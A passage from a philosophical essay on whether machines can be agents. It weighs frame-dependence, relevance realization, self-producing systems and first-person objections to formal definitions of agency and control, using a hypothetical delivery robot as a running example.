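Kagan and colleagues hold that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be an agent. They simulated one system of each class and plotted its output against its input. A simple thermostat switch produced fixed lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs, traced the same loop repeatedly. A memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that gradually drifted.

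These differences are real and measurable, but a system's class still depends on how we describe it. Suppose the delivery robot turns left when its estimated probability that the gate is shut is below a threshold, and it adjusts the threshold after each trip. If we count the threshold as part of the rule, the rule changes and the robot is in Class III. If we count it as a number in the robot's memory, the robot always follows the rule "compare the estimate with the stored number, then update the number", so it is in Class II. We can redescribe the adaptive memristor in the same way, since fixed equations govern how it adjusts its sensitivity.

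The proposal therefore still requires a decision about what counts as adaptation. Researchers could sensibly agree to count something as part of the rule if it changes much more slowly than the signals do, but that convention would also be part of a frame.

### Relative or arbitrary?

Velocity also depends on a frame. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Her velocity has a correct value in each frame, so it is not arbitrary.

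Whether a thermostat is an agent can depend on how an engineer chooses a boundary, a set of variables, a way to identify goals and a standard for adaptation. Once she has made these choices, she can find out by experiment. Someone who chooses differently may reach a different verdict, but should still agree that the thermostat would chill the room if its heater were replaced with a cooler.

The comparison with velocity fails in two ways. A simple rule converts a velocity from one frame to another, but nobody has found one that converts judgments about agency. Also, all steadily moving frames are equally good in physics, while some frames for agency are much better than others. For example, the second Martian can describe the meeting, but only with a great many signals.

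Whether a system is an agent depends on the frame, but that doesn't make the answer arbitrary, even though two good frames may sometimes disagree. Anyone who says that a machine is or isn't an agent should therefore specify the frame. Otherwise a company could draw the boundary around its robot's wheels and camera, leave out the server that plans the route, and call the robot a mere tool.

### Worlds without a list

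Even an observer who specifies a frame needs a list of variables. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no such list is possible for living things. They distinguish a "small world", where every problem is well defined, from the "large world" in which organisms live. A chess program's world is small because it contains only pieces, squares and legal moves. In a large world, an organism has to pick out what is relevant before it can apply any rules. Jaeger and colleagues call this *relevance realization*, and give several reasons why no algorithm could do it:

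- An indefinite number of features might matter in any situation, so nobody can list them in advance.
- The relevant features have nothing in common that could define them. To a microscopic paramecium, for instance, what matters about water is that it is as thick as syrup, but a porpoise hardly notices this.
- Narrowing down the features is itself a search problem, which needs its own list of possibilities, and so on without end.

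Rules of thumb don't solve the problem, because the organism would first have to recognise which rule suits the situation.

They make a similar argument about options. What the surroundings offer an organism depends on its goals and on what it can do, and each action may change all three, so new possibilities appear that nobody could have listed beforehand. The delivery robot has the options "left" and "right" because an engineer supplied them, whereas a person who found both roads blocked might wave down a passing boat.

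McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged that people are hard to model as automata. Their automata have fixed connections, but a person may pick up any object in the room, so the model would need a signal line from her to every object. They also accepted that nobody knows a person well enough to list her internal states. They used automata to explain what "can" means, but looked for a more practical language to express facts about people.

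Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan add that goals can be hard to formalise. A designer who represents a goal as a reward to maximise assumes that the goal obeys five axioms. One of these requires any two outcomes to be either ranked or tied, but someone may have no common scale on which to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. They also object to the habit of treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They think researchers can deal with these problems by describing goals in other ways and by studying agents that never stop adapting.

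### Agents that make themselves

Jaeger and colleagues think organisms can recognise what is relevant because they have goals of their own, the most basic of which is to stay alive. A cell continually rebuilds itself. Its enzymes speed up the reactions that produce more enzymes. If this process stops, the cell dies, so things can be good or bad for it. Nothing is good or bad for an algorithm in this way, and its goals come from outside. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that only organisms are true agents.

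In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, Farnsworth (2017) also requires an agent to be a self-producing system, or "Kantian whole". Some sets of chemicals have this property. For example, if the raw materials A and B are freely available, AA forms only with the help of BB, and BB only with the help of AA, then AA and BB keep each other in existence, although neither could have started the process alone.

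Farnsworth adds that a free agent must have more than one option with a non-zero probability, predict the results of its options using an internal model of itself, and choose among them by a goal generated within it. "Deep" free will requires at least two levels of goals, so that the agent can choose a lower goal to serve a higher one. A Mars rover does not have free will under these conditions, because people built it and gave it its goals. The rover and its design team together seem to meet the self-production requirement, much as a thermostat adapts only when it is considered together with its design process.

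Unlike Jaeger and colleagues, Farnsworth thinks the choosing itself can be computed. Farnsworth's design for a "free-will machine" has one program that works out the agent's possible responses, another that predicts the result of each, and a third that picks the best. A robot that also built and maintained itself could therefore qualify.

Farnsworth accepts that no agent chooses its highest goal, which organisms get from evolution. If a bacterium's inherited goal counts as its own because the goal is part of a self-maintaining body, it seems that an engineer's goal could become a self-maintaining robot's own in the same way. Self-production may well matter to whether anything can be good or bad for a system, but it doesn't reliably predict what the system will do, since a guided missile pursues its target without producing itself.

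### A robot that revises its own variables

Suppose the delivery robot is sometimes late and cannot explain why. It searches its camera records for anything that predicts the delays and finds that the bridge is often raised when boats are waiting upstream. It adds "boats waiting", a variable no engineer had listed, to its causal model. When the city replaces the bridge with a tunnel, the robot drops the variable.

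This is a problem for the argument that relevance cannot be computed. The robot can construct new features as it goes, just as a few rules of grammar can generate sentences that nobody has listed, so it doesn't need a complete list in advance. It only has to test whether a new variable improves its predictions, which doesn't require a definition of relevance that covers every situation.

Jaeger and colleagues reply to such proposals that machine learning always works within a frame that a programmer has supplied, perhaps implicitly. Any variable the robot invents, for example, has to be some function of its camera's pixels. But an animal's sense organs limit it in the same way. Evolution can give the animal's descendants new sense organs, but a robot could also order a new sensor.

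Animals also face the endless series of search problems. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms escape it by adapting, which means testing competing strategies against each other and keeping what works. They argue that this process needs no complete list of strategies. But a program can also vary its strategies and keep the successful ones. *Realize What Matters* (2026) translates the theory of relevance realization into computational principles for organising large amounts of information to suit a task. Jaeger and colleagues would call this mimicry, because they accept that algorithms can imitate the process but deny that algorithms can ever capture all of it.

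They base this partly on a conjecture by the biologist Robert Rosen that no computation can completely capture a system whose parts produce one another, a property he called "closure to efficient causation". The conjecture is open to dispute, and their own references include a 2009 paper by Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart, *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*. Even if the conjecture is true, it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Perhaps no program could reproduce everything a crow might do in its life, but it doesn't follow that no program can work out what matters in a new situation.

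A formal definition of agency also doesn't require agents to be computers. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) describes weak computationalism, the view that we can always model cognition computationally even if minds are not computers. It notes that critics of this view have proposed describing cognition with continuous dynamical systems coupled to a body and its surroundings. But those systems are mathematical too, like the equations Kalman used to define controllability, so this alternative would still allow formal definitions but in a different formalism.

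The robot still evaluates its new variables by whether they help it deliver parcels, a goal that someone else gave it. If it also revised its goals by standards it had developed itself, the main remaining difference from an organism would be that it did not produce its own body. Jaeger and colleagues would then have to show that relevance depends on a system producing its own body.

Their argument does imply that an engineer has to keep revising her analysis of a system that can revise its variables. A diagram she drew before the robot noticed the boats, for example, cannot show whether the robot has an incentive to interfere with them.

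### Does a third-person definition change the subject?

On one view, a definition that describes an agent from outside leaves out what makes her decision a choice. A woman deciding whether to confess to a theft, for example, wants to know what she *should* do, not what she will do, and nobody else can settle this for her. Even if a neuroscientist reliably forecast that she would stay silent, she would still have to make up her mind, and she could not justify her silence to the victim by saying that the forecast had been right.

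Responsibility may also belong to relationships between people. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that we hold people responsible through attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. We tend to suspend these attitudes when we see someone only as a problem to manage or treat. Knowing which of a robot's internal states made the difference to its turn doesn't tell us whether resenting it makes sense. Jaeger and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, add that genuine care requires an agent to take responsibility for its partial view of the world, and to stand by it even when that requires great sacrifice.

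*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes this line of thought further, using a 1986 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. It argues that we cannot coherently describe a system as computing anything without referring to purposeful human activity. Consider a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. It computes "and" if we read a high voltage as 1, but "or" if we read it as 0. If computation depends on human purposes in this way, it can't explain what a purpose is.

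*From Maps to Metabolism* acknowledges that fewer consistent readings remain as a system becomes more complex, a point similar to the counting argument about Martians. The robot also turns the same way however anyone reads its circuits, because the same voltages move its wheels. So this example is a better argument about what the robot's symbols mean than about its control over where it goes.

List answers the broader objection by treating consciousness, free will and moral responsibility as separate questions. He regards consciousness as a first-person matter, free will as something we can describe in the third person, and moral responsibility as normative. A being that behaved just like a person but experienced nothing could have free will in his sense. He prefers "thin" definitions, which build in few assumptions, so that people can investigate how the three are related.

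*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* describes its disagreement with List in similar terms. The paper tries to explain an act that settles something its earlier causes left open, while List tries to explain agency and control as functions of a system. A critic could say that this difference in targets concedes the objection, but whether List has changed the subject depends on what someone wanted to know. A third-person account can fully answer an engineer who asks why a robot turned left, but not the woman deciding whether to confess.

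### Definitions that serve a purpose

A defender of formal definitions can therefore say that a definition used for design need only serve its purpose. McCarthy and Hayes call a representation "metaphysically adequate" if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts about the aspect that interests us. In their example, physicists derive the properties of a gas by treating it as a huge number of particles, but in practice people describe a sample of gas by its pressure and temperature. Similarly, a definition of control serves its purpose if it helps an engineer find out which signal turned the wheels, even if it leaves out what it is like to choose.

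Part of the first-person standpoint can also be formalised. McCarthy and Hayes intended their notion of "can" for a program to use while deciding what to do. Such a program needs information about which machine it controls. Suppose two identical robots have the same complete map, which shows a robot at each end of a narrow bridge. If the rule is that the robot at the north end goes first, neither can work out from the map alone whether to go or wait. Each also needs information about which robot on the map it is. A programmer can supply this with one more variable, though that would not make the robot care which end it was at.

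The defence has limits, because people affected by the same machine have different purposes. A manufacturer might define control so that anyone with a stop button controls the robot. The operator would then count as in control during every accident, even one she saw on video ten seconds too late to prevent. That definition might help the manufacturer in court, but it wouldn't help an injured pedestrian find out who could have prevented the accident. Someone has to decide which purposes count, because the answer can't be derived mathematically.

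People can also use a definition for a purpose it was not designed for. A jury that heard an expert testify that a drone had "free will" might well blame the drone and excuse its commander, although List's definition doesn't support that conclusion. Technical terms such as "empowerment" and "instrumental control incentive" are less likely to be misused this way, because people have fewer expectations about what they mean.

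Some design goals also concern the first-person standpoint. MacDermott and colleagues want their causal account of agency to help protect human agency. Suppose an assistant suggests what a user should eat, read and say in reply, and she gradually stops thinking of these decisions as hers. Her empowerment might be unchanged, because she could still do everything she could do before. The assistant's designers would have to ask her whether it had weakened her agency in the sense that matters to her.
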